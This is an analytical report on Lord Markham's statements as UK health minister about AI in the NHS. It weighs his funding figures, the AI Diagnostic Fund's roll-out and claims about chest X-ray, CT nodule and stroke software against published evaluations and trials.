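# Lord Markham's ministerial statements on AI in the NHS, 2022 to 2024

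## Lord Markham's role and the AI spending he answered for

Lord Markham (Nicholas Markham) was the Conservative health minister in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, from September 2022 to July 2024. He answered members' questions about what the government was doing with artificial intelligence (AI) in the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The questions covered breast screening, software that reads scans, hospital productivity and future staffing needs. The evidence behind his answers varied widely in quality. He supported some with only a sum of money, and others with a count of hospitals that had installed a product, a measured result or a forecast. Even the sums of money, which should be the easiest to check, are difficult to verify.

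The government's official biography, *Lord Markham CBE*, lists him as Parliamentary Under Secretary of State, the lowest ministerial rank, at the Department of Health and Social Care from 22 September 2022 to 5 July 2024. UK Parliament's *Lord Markham* gives the same dates, and Parliament's membership data show that he joined the Lords on 7 October 2022, two weeks after becoming a minister. The OECD listed his brief, for a meeting of health ministers, as NHS buildings, data and technology, and NHS finance and innovation. "I am a businessman by background," he told MPs in March 2023 (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He had been strategy director at the broadcaster ITV, finance chief at the retailer Laura Ashley and chief executive of the pay-television company Top Up TV.

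### Three forms of statement

A written answer is a minister's published reply to a peer's written question. Officials usually draft it in the minister's name. An oral question is asked in the Lords chamber, where any peer may follow the minister's first reply with a supplementary question. The minister answers supplementary questions without a script, so his replies show his own understanding and mistakes. A repeated Statement is a government announcement from the House of Commons that the minister reads out again in the Lords, or that peers take as read, before they question him on it.

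Statements repeated from the Commons need the most care in quoting. On 30 March 2023, Lord Markham told peers that he would "repeat in the form of a Statement" an answer from the Commons (*Junior Doctors' Strikes*, 2023, on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the parliamentary record). The text began by thanking an MP for his question, but the "I" in it was another minister, so quoting the passage as Lord Markham's opinion misattributes it. His remarks to peers afterwards can be attributed to him.

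Lord Markham explained his own view more clearly at the committee session of March 2023 than in most of his written answers. He told the MPs that "the biggest misnomer about the national health service is the word 'national'". The NHS had plenty of innovation, he said, but had difficulty spreading good ideas from one hospital to the rest.

### The NHS AI Lab and the AI Award

The AI spending Lord Markham answered for came from the NHS AI Lab, a programme that began before he took office. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, launched the Lab in August 2019 with a promise of £250 million, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024). The department ran it jointly with NHS England, which oversees the health service. The Lab paid for work on ethics and regulation and for a national database of Covid-19 chest images, but most of its money went to the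 AI in Health and Care Award (the AI Award), a competition for companies, universities and hospitals with AI products to develop or test.

The Accelerated Access Collaborative, an NHS partnership for bringing in new products, ran the competition with the National Institute for Health Research. In 2023 it handed the award over to the Lab to be closed down, as NHS England recounts in *Planning and implementing real-world artificial intelligence (AI) evaluations*.

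NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence in Health and Care Award* groups winners into four phases and gives each phase's funding limits. Phase 1 paid up to £150,000 for a feasibility study of six to twelve months. Phase 2 paid for prototypes and early clinical evaluation. Phase 3 typically paid £500,000 to £1.5 million a project for a first test in real NHS settings. Phase 4 typically paid £1 million to £7 million to introduce a product that already had market authorisation at several NHS sites and evaluate it there.

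NHS England's *AI in Health and Care Award winners* lists 28 awards in phase 1 and 23 in phase 2, so 51 of the 86 funded work that came before first real-world testing. These include an algorithm for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults and a tool for finding patterns in patients' complaints. At £150,000 each, the phase 1 awards can have cost no more than £4.2 million in total, so about a third of the products received only a few per cent of the money.

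Lord Markham told the committee that a week earlier he had attended an awards ceremony for AI innovators, whom he described as small start-up companies receiving "some seed funding". He may have meant the third round of the AI Award, which Digital Health News' *DHSC awards £16 million for pioneering AI research* (2023) reported on 3 March. If so, his description fits only some of the winners. The government's announcement, which James Wild MP reposted as *Thousands of patients to benefit from quicker diagnosis and more accurate tests*, included £2.5 million for Medtronic, which supplies devices and therapies for more than 30 chronic diseases. The consultancy Deloitte had won a phase 4 award in the first round.

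The Lab never received its full £250 million. NHS England told Digital Health News in May 2024 that the department had cut the total to £139 million. Arden & GEM's *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* gives £143.5 million, and the Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* gives £170 million. Arden & GEM's paper attributes the cut to a spending review but gives no date, so the decision cannot be linked to Lord Markham. The programme ended in 2024. University of Edinburgh researchers commissioned by NHS England to evaluate it credited the Lab with "considerable progress" but found that its products had been difficult to scale up, according to Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025).

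Answers in which Lord Markham names the Lab are hard to find. In three written answers on the spending, in May, June and July 2023, he credited the department and the award. When a peer asked in December 2023 how the government would bring advanced technologies into the NHS, Lord Markham mentioned neither the Lab nor AI (Parallel Parliament, *NHS: Standards*, 2023). The department did name the Lab when an MP asked how much of the award money would go to mental health. It put the amount at £1,933,883 in its answer, also on Parallel Parliament.

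### £123 million for 86 technologies

In April 2023 a peer asked what the government was doing to understand and plan for the impact of AI in all NHS clinical settings over the medium term. Lord Markham's written answer of 15 May, in Parallel Parliament's *NHS: Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dealt mainly with money already committed. He said the department had "provided £123 million to 86 AI technologies" through the AI Award, and that these "could support" clinicians in stroke diagnosis, cancer screening and the care of patients at home. The rest of the answer was about regulation.

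He used the figure again on 26 June, in Parallel Parliament's *Radiotherapy* (2023), and on 5 July, in a second answer under the same heading. Both answers were about software that outlines healthy organs on a scan so that clinicians can avoid irradiating them. In July he added that the award money was meant "to generate more evidence and test the feasibility" of such tools.

The wording came from the department, which had given the figures of £123 million and 86 technologies in its press release of 23 June, *£21 million to roll out artificial intelligence across the NHS*. Andrew Stephenson, a health minister in the Commons, gave the same figures on 7 March 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Health Services*, 2024).

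Digital Health News, in its report on the June announcement, gave the number of technologies funded by the same £123 million as 84. The release on the government's website gives 86, a figure the department had already used in March and Lord Markham repeated three days after the announcement. The most likely cause of the difference seems to be a reporter's error or an early copy of the release.

The later fall to £113 million is harder to explain. The change of government in July 2024 does not account for it, because Digital Health News was already reporting £113 million, for 83 projects, at the start of June, when Lord Markham was still in office. Lord Vallance, a science minister in the new Labour government, used the lower sum in October 2024 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Diseases* (2024), and Baroness Merron, a Labour health minister in the Lords, used it in January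 2025 in Parallel Parliament's *Diagnosis: Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both kept the count of 86.

Neither the department nor NHS England appears to have explained the missing £10 million. The obvious possible cause is the cut to the Lab's budget. Cancelling awards would reduce both the total funding and the number of awards, which would fit the figure of 83, but later ministers again gave the number as 86.

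NHS England's *£36 million boost for AI technologies to revolutionise NHS care* (2021) lists £50 million for 42 products in the first round and £36 million for 38 in the second. The third round added nearly £16 million for nine, bringing the total to about £102 million for 89 awards. In 2021, the plan had been to distribute £140 million.

The verb may be part of the trouble. Lord Markham wrote "provided", the press office "invested", Stephenson "allocated", and NHS England, in *The Artificial Intelligence in Health and Care Award*, "committed". "Allocated" was the better word, because some of the money can hardly have reached the projects by May 2023, when Lord Markham said the department had provided it. By Stephenson's count, only 48 of the 86 awards had finished by March 2024, and three were due to run until September 2026.

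### Live in 40% of acute trusts

A peer could learn from the spending answer that the government had set aside over £100 million and that a competition had picked 80-odd products for development or testing, but not whether any patient was better off. The department sometimes conflated funding products with helping patients. In the March 2023 announcement it described the awards as "supporting over 300,000 patients", and Steve Barclay, then health secretary, said around 300,000 people had "already benefited". That figure counted patients whose care involved a product, whether or not it helped them.

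In a blog post dated 23 June 2023, *How we are delivering innovation in health and social care services*, the Department of Health and Social Care wrote that the 86 technologies were live in more than 340 primary care networks, which are groups of GP practices, and in 40% of acute trusts. (A trust is an NHS organisation that runs hospitals or other services in an area.) The 40% figure has no firm date, because the department must have revised the post later. The text mentions 64 trusts receiving money from the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund for scan-reading tools, which the department announced only on 23 June.

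Labour ministers repeated the figure with small changes. Lord Vallance said the Lab had supported the deployment of 86 technologies "into 40% of NHS acute trusts". Baroness Merron said they had "been live" there, and Karin Smyth, a health minister in the Commons, said they had "been used" there (Parallel Parliament, *NHS Trusts*, 2025).

Lord Vallance's figure of 40% of England's acute trusts presumably counts every trust where at least one of the 86 products had run somewhere. His sentence cannot be literally true of all 86, because 51 of the awards were for feasibility studies and early development, and NHS England's *Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Care Award* describes products at those stages as not yet having market authorisation. Baroness Merron later put the number of acute and specialist trusts at 137 (Parallel Parliament, *Health Services*, 2025), so 40%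 would be about 55 trusts. None of the ministers said how many departments, scans or patients were involved, or whether the products were still in use.

A product can also be live without clinicians using it. In its review of the award's evaluations, NHS England describes an AI tool for chest images that was to have a comparative trial at eight sites, four with the tool and four without. The project recruited only two sites. They sent fewer images than expected, and the feedback was that clinicians were not using the output to inform patient care. The evaluators dropped the trial and instead compared the tool's results with past clinical assessments. They also planned to survey 60 clinicians, asking among other things what they would do if they disagreed with the AI. On the department's measure, both hospitals could have counted towards the 40%.

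NHS England commissioned independent evaluations of 13 phase 4 products. A review that ended in March 2023, two months before Lord Markham's standard answer, found interim results for four of them. A year later, Stephenson told MPs that the projects' evaluations were "not publicly released" and that phase 1 and 2 projects did not have to submit one.

Some evidence of benefit emerged after Lord Markham left office. Arden & GEM, the NHS support unit that handled the economics for the Edinburgh team, estimated that one tool for urgent treatment decisions had saved over £44 million across 150,000 patients, against a project cost of £1.25 million. The estimate covers only that one mature product, not the other 85.

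In *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, two of the Edinburgh evaluators, Cresswell and Williams (2026), compared the Lab with two earlier NHS technology programmes and explained the habit of counting inputs. They found that ministers' announcements of imminent progress put the people running such programmes under pressure to show quick results. Outcomes took longer to appear than the programmes lasted and good baseline data were missing, so staff often measured inputs instead. One policy maker told them of colleagues who "genuinely just want to measure something".

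A companion study by Mozaffar, Williams and colleagues (2026), *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence*, found that products tended to stall after the pilots. They lacked a clear route from a funded test to routine purchase, money for expansion, and hospitals able to reorganise their work around the products.

On 26 March 2026, Lord Markham, by then an opposition spokesman on science and technology, told the Lords of a joke that the NHS "has more pilots than British Airways" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He complained that AI budgets were scattered across hundreds of hospitals and asked the government to centralise them. He had put much the same view to the committee three years earlier. It fits poorly with the written answers of 2023, in which the department's work was measured by 86 products, most of them not yet at the pilot stage.

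## The £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund and what its roll-out showed

The AI Award mostly paid companies and hospitals to develop and test products. The government used the AI Diagnostic Fund to try to get finished products into everyday use. Steve Barclay, the Health Secretary, announced the £21 million fund on 23 June 2023. The Department of Health and Social Care said trusts could bid for any AI diagnostic tool they wanted to deploy, provided it was value for money. The department had in mind imaging tools that offer decision support, where the software suggests a finding or a priority and a clinician decides.

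The department wanted the tools to help patients "this winter", only about six months away. Barclay wrote in Digital Health's *Health secretary new funding for AI can help rejuvenate the NHS* (2023) that he wanted the NHS to go "much further and faster" in adopting AI. He also promised to bring AI for stroke diagnosis to every stroke network in England by the end of 2023, up from 86% of networks.

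Lord Markham's brief covered NHS technology, but he seems to have said little about the fund in the Lords. His two written answers on radiotherapy software, both within a fortnight of the fund's announcement, dealt with the AI Award. In 2025, after he had left office, the Labour minister Baroness Merron told peers in an answer on Parallel Parliament that the fund covered chest X-rays and chest CT scans in 12 imaging networks, which are groups of trusts that share radiology services and systems. A CT scan is a three-dimensional X-ray scan, more detailed than a single chest X-ray.

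### Who received the money

NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* also reports 12 networks covering 64 trusts, with priority for tools that help clinicians read chest X-rays. English hospitals take more than 600,000 of these X-rays a month. Baroness Merron counted 67 trusts out of 137, so the fund reached about half of England's acute and specialist trusts.

An even split would have given each network £1.75 million and each trust about £330,000. The only local award with a published figure, reported in NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Diagnostic services in Cheshire and Merseyside win funding*, was up to £1.2 million for nine trusts, or about £133,000 each. At that rate, awards to all 64 trusts would have totalled only £8.5 million. Some of the nine are specialist hospitals, which may take fewer X-rays, but either other networks must have received far more per trust or the fund must have paid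 for things besides the software.

Neither the department's announcement nor NHS England's description of the fund gives the number of years of software subscription the money would cover. Hospitals generally rent this kind of software. When NICE (the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on whether treatments and technologies are worth using) estimated the cost of chest X-ray tools, it counted a one-off set-up charge and an annual subscription.

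Trusts also bore at least part of the cost of staff time. In the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three researchers who evaluated the fund, the economist Kevin Herbert said that trusts had turned IT specialists, data managers and even clinicians into project managers, some on top of their normal jobs and others instead of them. Herbert called the implementation costs "quite modest" for a radiology department, but said that trusts' records of them had notable gaps.

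### How the software handles a chest X-ray

qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai, is one widely studied product. When a radiographer takes an X-ray, the hospital's system replaces the patient's identifying details with a code and sends the image to qXR over the internet. The software checks it for 29 kinds of abnormality. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes how it then returns a copy to the hospital's image archive, with the suspicious area marked and the finding labelled. If the software classifies the image as abnormal, it can also send an alert to the radiologists' worklist so that someone reads that image first.

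Such a tool could therefore help a radiologist notice something easy to miss, such as a nodule (a small spot on the lung that is usually harmless but may be an early cancer). It could also shorten the wait for patients whose X-rays look worrying, who usually need a CT scan next.

Staff at hospitals in the fund had to finish their own assessment of an X-ray before looking at the software's, and their view took precedence. The software could still affect patients before anyone had looked at their X-rays, because it changed the order of the queue. One network sorted its images into "critical", "high" and "standard".

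### Buying before the evidence was complete

Three months after Barclay's announcement, NICE published its assessment of 14 AI products for analysing chest X-rays of people whom GPs had referred. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays* (2023) found no relevant evidence for ten of them, including qXR. Most of the studies it found used old images, often from patients whose route to hospital was unclear. The route matters because lung cancer is rare among people whom GPs send for an X-ray, and a tool that performs well on sicker hospital patients may do worse on them.

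None of the studies measured the time to a CT scan or a diagnosis, and none suggested that radiologists read faster with the software. NICE could not tell whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, which included missed cancers and unnecessary CT scans. It concluded that the NHS should use the tools only in research. Hospitals that already had them could keep using them if they evaluated the results and a clinician reviewed every image. The money was to come from companies, research budgets or "non-core NHS funding".

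The fund arguably met the condition about money, since it was separate national funding. It less clearly met the limit to research. In response, NHS England planned evaluations in the hospitals, with the National Institute for Health and Care Research, to fill the evidence gaps that NICE had listed. NICE now describes the fund as a source of the missing evidence.

Doctors' leaders made the same case to Barclay in Downing Street in autumn 2023. The Royal College of Pathologists' *Embracing AI to support the NHS in delivering early diagnoses* (2024) summarises the discussion. Radiologists were already using at least 20 AI tools on chest X-rays, and those present agreed that nobody could say with confidence how AI was affecting patients' outcomes or clinicians' efficiency. They thought the fund was "an excellent opportunity" to start finding out. The summary presents the products too favourably,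 because it reports that NICE had provisionally approved them and wanted more economic evidence but omits that NICE had also found their clinical effectiveness unknown.

The argument for buying early is reasonable. NICE wanted evidence from ordinary NHS practice, which hospitals can produce only by using the tools. Waiting would also have taken years, because LungIMPACT, the randomised trial that NICE thought most likely to help, started in July 2023 and did not report until March 2026.

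But the argument depends on hospitals measuring the software's effects, and many could not. The fund required each network to supply figures from before the software arrived as a condition of releasing the money. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) had submissions from only eight of 11 networks for *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, another of the evaluators, told the Nuffield Trust he was surprised at "just how poorly equipped many trusts are" to monitor the effects. This ability apparently played no part in choosing which sites received money.

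### Why the tools missed the winter

The main study of the roll-out is *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025). A team led by University College London followed ten of the 12 networks between March and September 2024, and six trusts in more detail. They interviewed 51 people, sat in on 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

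Networks were meant to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. The three networks that the team studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, four to ten months late. The first hospitals in the programme began using the software on patients in May 2024, too late for the winter that Barclay had in mind. Lord Markham left office two months later. By November 2024 the tools were working in 24 of 66 trusts, and by June 2025, two years after the announcement, in 43.

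Much of the delay came from NHS procurement. Each network received between four and nine bids and had to assemble a panel to judge them. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Sixteen companies bid and only two won, and the losers sent in queries, complaints of bias and legal challenges. After choosing a product, a network had no authority to sign the contract for its member trusts, so in some networks one trust signed on behalf of the rest, while in others every trust signed its own.

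After that, the work had to be repeated in each hospital. Trusts had different systems for storing images, so engineers often had to connect the software separately at each one. Trusts also had their own forms for approving data use and patient safety, many would not accept a form designed elsewhere, and some approval committees met rarely. Winter pressures, one reason for the rapid timetable, also left staff with less time for this work. Projects moved faster where a trust had a dedicated project manager.

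The delays were foreseeable, since clinicians at the Downing Street meeting had put the average time for introducing a new healthcare technology at 12 to 18 months. The evaluation may understate the problems, because one of the two networks that did not take part was struggling badly with implementation at the time. The delays also prevented the researchers from observing the tools in everyday use, and they interviewed no patients.

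Lord Markham had described this problem before the fund existed, telling the Health and Social Care Committee in March 2023 that the challenge was "often not the innovation" but "the adoption". Three years later, in opposition, he emphasised money, telling the Lords that "the challenge is always the scale-up funding" and that without it Britain loses its best innovations to America. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, spoke of private investment and a sovereign AI fund but did not address his point about hospital budgets (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

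His argument about money had some support. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR response to the announcement of an AI Diagnostics Fund* called funding "a major barrier" and said the college had been asking for such a fund. Yet the fund supplied central money for scaling up, close to what he was asking for in 2026, and most trusts still took well over a year to get the software running. The delays were in contracts, computer systems and approvals that remained under local control, which fits his 2023 diagnosis better than his later one.

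### A faster report but no faster diagnosis

LungIMPACT tested whether moving suspicious X-rays up the queue helps patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs requested at five English trusts. The software, qXR, examined every image and, on randomly chosen days, alerted radiologists to the abnormal ones so they could read those first.

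The alerts cut the median wait for a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34, but made no clear difference to anything that followed. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without them. Many of these scans had nothing to do with the original X-ray, but among scans done within two weeks, the median was also the same with or without alerts, at eight days. For the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with the alerts and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 17% shorter wait to a 16% longer one, so a modest benefit is still possible.

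Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, explained why in an account by UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust where he works. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," he said, listing the CT appointment and the clinic slot among the later steps. The national standard is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and only 477 patients in the whole trial had one in that time. In an earlier and much smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays on the spot and sent patients straight for a CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

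The result is relevant to the fund because eight of the ten networks in the University College London evaluation had chosen tools that reorder the queue. Woznitza and colleagues advise against using that feature for X-rays that GPs request. Some networks also used their tools on emergency or hospital patients, whom the trial did not include.

The trial also did not compare having the software with not having it, since radiologists could see its markings on every day of the study, so it does not show whether the markings help them find more cancers. In 53 of the 558 cancer cases, the software had flagged the X-ray and the radiologist had reported it as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had judged the image abnormal. But acting on every flag would take a lot of extra work. The software and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of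 X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of those disagreements and found nothing that needed action in about four-fifths of them.

The fund's own evaluators reported results the same month from hospitals that were using the tools. Where they could measure it, the software had prioritised about 90% of the images that raised a high suspicion of cancer, and radiologists were more likely to report these within 24 hours. Follow-up numbers rose in some trusts and fell in others. The economists judged the tools cost-effective, with lower overall costs and better health than in the period just before deployment, but Herbert described the health gain as "negligible". The comparison with an earlier period could also reflect other changes in the hospitals. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

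### Stroke software had a head start

By contrast, most networks already had AI for stroke in 2023. The software examines brain scans and helps doctors decide quickly who needs a thrombectomy, an operation to pull a clot out of a blocked artery. Many patients must transfer to a specialist hospital for the operation, so time saved on the scan can matter.

NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) places the roll-out to all stroke centres in summer 2024, some six months after Barclay's deadline. Barclay may still have technically met the deadline, because he had promised to reach every stroke network, and a network could have had the software before all its hospitals did. In January 2025, Baroness Merron told peers in an answer published on Parallel Parliament that doctors were using the software in 100% of stroke units.

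The evidence for it is also better, though it comes from an observational study. Researchers followed 26 hospitals before and after they introduced one product, Brainomix 360 Stroke. The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy doubled from 2.3% to 4.6% at these hospitals, and rose from 1.6% to 2.6% at hospitals without the software, according to Wilkinson (2025), in *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients*. Subtracting the second rise from the first leaves about 13 extra thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients, a little over half the increase reported in the headline.

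Hospitals that send patients elsewhere for thrombectomy transferred them 64 minutes sooner when they used the software. Patients whose scans it had reviewed were also more likely to leave hospital in good condition, with no increase in deaths. Part of that advantage may reflect how patients were selected. If doctors tended to run the software when they already suspected a treatable clot, those patients would have had more thrombectomies anyway.

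### Every trust by 2029

In June 2026 the Labour government announced another £20 million to put AI chest X-ray tools into every NHS trust in England by 2029. Its announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, called the technology "proven", less than three months after the LungIMPACT results. NICE last reviewed its 2023 guidance in February 2025, and the only change it noted was the removal of one product no longer available in the UK.

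The government said the tools had given over four million patients a faster diagnosis or all-clear for lung cancer. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reported more cautiously that hospitals had used them "to support the assessment of" that many people. Showing that diagnosis was faster would require a comparison with similar patients who went without the software. The announcement includes only "early data" that radiologists now take an average of four days to analyse scans, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". As worded, this compares the current average with only the most complex earlier cases. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, nevertheless presented it as four fewer days of uncertainty for someone waiting to hear about a shadow on the lung.

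If the new money goes only to the 70 or so trusts that the first round left out, it comes to less than £290,000 each, slightly below the earlier average. Michelle Mitchell, chief executive of Cancer Research UK, welcomed the funding in the government's press release. She added that AI could speed up cancer diagnosis only with "sufficient workforce, capacity and well-designed pathways".

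## What he said about accuracy, speed and safety, and the studies that test it

Lord Markham seldom gave peers a measured result for an AI product. The clearest one he did give was a claim about speed in the Statement on lung cancer screening, which Barclay had written for the Commons and Markham repeated in the Lords on 26 June 2023, three days after Barclay announced the AI Diagnostic Fund. In the Statement, Barclay promised screening for people aged 55 to 74 at high risk of lung cancer. He also said that the government was "investing £123 million in AI tools such as Veye Chest", which let radiologists "review lung X-rays 40% faster".

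### Scans, not X-rays

Parallel Parliament's *Lung Cancer Screening* (2023) records that Lord Markham began his reply to peers with "a small correction", saying that the Statement should have referred to lung "scans", not X-rays. He explained that he had read out the mistake "because I was told I should" repeat the text verbatim.

The correction matters because software that finds and measures nodules can save far more work on a CT scan, where a radiologist has to search a whole stack of cross-sections for nodules a few millimetres wide, than on a single X-ray image. The *Veye Chest* entry in the Royal College of Radiologists' register of AI products lists the tool for CT only. NICE found no evidence of a similar saving for chest X-rays.

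He also did not correct the next sentence of the Statement, in which Barclay concluded that "suspicious X-rays are followed up sooner" and that patients start treatment more quickly. Even with the right word, that conclusion does not follow from faster reading. In the LungIMPACT trial, faster X-ray reports did not lead to earlier diagnoses.

The £123 million was for the whole AI Award, not just Veye Chest. The award to Aidence, the Dutch company that makes Veye Chest, went towards a study of how the software affects radiologists' decisions on routine chest CT scans. The University of Edinburgh (2021) announced the study with the company.

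### Where the 40% came from

Barclay gave no source, but the most likely one is a small Dutch experiment. In *Higher agreement between readers with deep learning CAD software* (CAD is computer-aided detection), Hempel, Engbersen and colleagues (2022) asked two radiologists to assess 50 patients' chest CT scans for nodules, first unaided and then, six months later, with Veye Chest. The first radiologist's average time per patient fell from 226 seconds to 151 (33.4%), and the second's from 321 seconds to 184 (42.6%). Aidence promoted the result as a saving of about 40%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Aidence highlights study on CAD for lung nodules*.

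With the software, the two radiologists also agreed more often about what should happen to the patient. But 50 patients and two readers are weak evidence for a claim about radiologists in general, and all five authors listed Aidence as an affiliation. Both radiologists worked without the software first, so anything else that made them faster the second time would have made the software look more effective. They also reported about a third fewer nodules with it, which left them less to write. For patients where they reported the same number both times, they were still 38% and 30% faster with the software.

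The most important limit is that the researchers timed only the work on nodules. The radiologists ignored everything else on the scan, which they could not do with a real patient.

A much larger study of the same software in everyday use appeared in September 2026. Researchers at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam compared 19,190 chest CT scans from before the hospital introduced it with 20,133 from afterwards. The median reporting time fell 14.6%, from 21.3 minutes to 18.2, as Hall reported in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (2026). Reporting time fell by 25% for chest specialists and 2.6% for general radiologists. Scans from the emergency department took 7.1% longer to report, according to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*.

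The Rotterdam saving is larger in minutes than the one in the 2022 experiment but smaller as a percentage, because a whole report takes much longer than the nodule part of it. The Rotterdam times include interruptions, and a comparison of one year with another can also reflect other changes in a department. The researchers did not check whether the reports were as accurate.

In a randomised trial, an AI nodule tool did not save radiologists time. Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening* describes the trial, in which 911 people had low-dose CT scans. Radiologists with the tool took 15 seconds longer on average, a difference that was not significant, and recommended twice as many follow-up scans. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) covers what appears to be the same trial. It reports that radiologists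 found nodules in 52.9% of people with AI and 32.6% without it, but nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during follow-up. These people had booked their own health checks, so they probably had a lower risk of cancer than the smokers and former smokers whom the NHS screens.

Barclay could fairly have said only that radiologists in one small study dealt with lung nodules on CT scans 33% to 43% faster. None of the peers who spoke after the Statement asked about the figure.

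### NICE's advice nine days later

NICE published *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived computer-aided detection (CAD) software* on 5 July 2023. Its *Recommendations* limit the software to research use in people who have symptoms of lung cancer or who had a chest scan for an unrelated reason. Screening centres may use it alongside a clinician's review, provided they gather more evidence. The same conditions apply to all 11 products NICE listed, including Veye Lung Nodules (formerly Veye Chest).

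NICE's *Committee discussion* gives the reasons. Five screening studies had compared clinicians' accuracy with and without software, but none used Veye. In nearly all of them, clinicians using software correctly identified more people with nodules but also wrongly identified more people without them. Some of the extra nodules would be cancers, but others would lead to unnecessary repeat scans, radiation and months of worry. In all nine studies of reading time, clinicians read scans faster with software, but researchers had run the studies at least partly in "laboratory-like conditions", and NICE wanted to know whether software would also save time in practice.

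NICE's economic model, which it called exploratory, assumed a price of £2 a scan. In the model, the software was slightly cheaper and slightly better for patients than a clinician alone when used for screening. For other patients it was slightly worse, because of unnecessary follow-up.

So the guidance supported the use that Barclay and Lord Markham had in mind, but not the Statement's confidence in it. The NHS had already included such software in the protocol for its screening pilot. *AI-powered nodule detection, reporting, and patient management*, a web page by Veye's seller, DeepHealth, reports the use of Veye at 41 of the pilot's 45 sites.

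### 17% or 1.7%

Later in the debate, Baroness Merron asked again whether treatment would keep pace with the extra diagnoses. Lord Markham answered with figures from the pilot. Only 1.4% of people had needed treatment, he said, and another "17% or so" were fine but had something that doctors wanted to check. He then consulted his notes, apologised and said that "about 1.7% have nodules". The "other 80% or so", he said, had nothing to worry about.

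The first nodule figure, 17%, must be right, because the three groups then add up to 98.4%, which is close enough to 100% for rounded numbers. Using 1.7% would bring the total to only 83.1%, leaving out about one person in six. He most likely misread a decimal point.

The pilot's records also suggest that more than 1.7% of people were called back early. Ipsos' *Targeted Lung Health Check Evaluation* (2024) reports that about 101,400 people had a first scan, 13,600 had a follow-up scan at three months and 5,400 had one at twelve months. Some people may have had both follow-ups, so between 13% and 19% were called back early. At a rate of 1.7%, only about 1,700 people would have been called back, an eighth of the number who had a three-month scan.

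Even 17% is not really the share of people with nodules, which NICE's model put at 50.9%, though its clinical experts thought that too high. Lord Markham's figure is closer to the share whose nodules needed an early second look, which was about 11% in earlier British trials, according to *Patients' experiences of, and psychological responses to, surveillance for pulmonary nodules*.

His cancer figure was about right. Ipsos found cancer in 1.5% of people scanned at the sites that supplied individual records. For the full pilot, *Targeted Lung Health Check Programme Final Evaluation Report* (Mouland, Lawrie and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,748 cancers among 163,000 people, or 1.7%. It estimates that the pilot had led to 781 additional early-stage diagnoses by 2022, with no measurable effect on deaths yet. These results are for screening as a whole, and nobody has measured the software's contribution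 separately.

### How software follows a nodule

Lord Markham told peers that people with nodules would return for scans every three to six months, "using AI technology to see whether or not the nodules are growing". The software outlines the nodule in each cross-section and adds up its volume. It then retrieves the earlier scan, finds the same nodule there and compares the two. From the change it works out how long the nodule would take to double in size:

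doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 ÷ ln (new volume ÷ old volume)

AuntMinnie describes a 65-year-old woman in the Rotterdam study whose nodule grew from 510 to 739 cubic millimetres in 116 days. The formula gives a doubling time of about 217 days, and the software displayed 216. She had early lung cancer. The nodule's volume had risen by 45%, but if it kept its shape, it was only 13% wider, a difference of about a millimetre that someone measuring by hand could easily miss.

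The calculation is simple, but the software must first find the nodule and draw its edge correctly, which is difficult. For *Validation of a deep learning computer aided system*, researchers at the University of Edinburgh ran Veye Chest on 337 CT scans at a setting that missed few nodules but produced relatively many false alarms. Lord Markham described growth tracking as part of a "well thought-out" service shortly before NICE listed it among the uses that needed more evidence.

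### Radiotherapy and prostate cancer

In his two written answers on radiotherapy software, in June and July 2023, Lord Markham named two projects with money from the AI Award. One came from the company Mirada Medical and the other, OSAIRIS, from Cambridge University Hospitals. Both aimed to automate the outlining of healthy organs, which clinicians were doing by hand.

In June he wrote that this "could speed up" the outlining and help patients start treatment sooner. In July he wrote that the tools "could significantly reduce" the time from referral to treatment. The July claim is much bolder, since outlining is only one of the steps between a referral and a first treatment. Neither answer on Parallel Parliament includes a measurement, but both present the tools as still under test.

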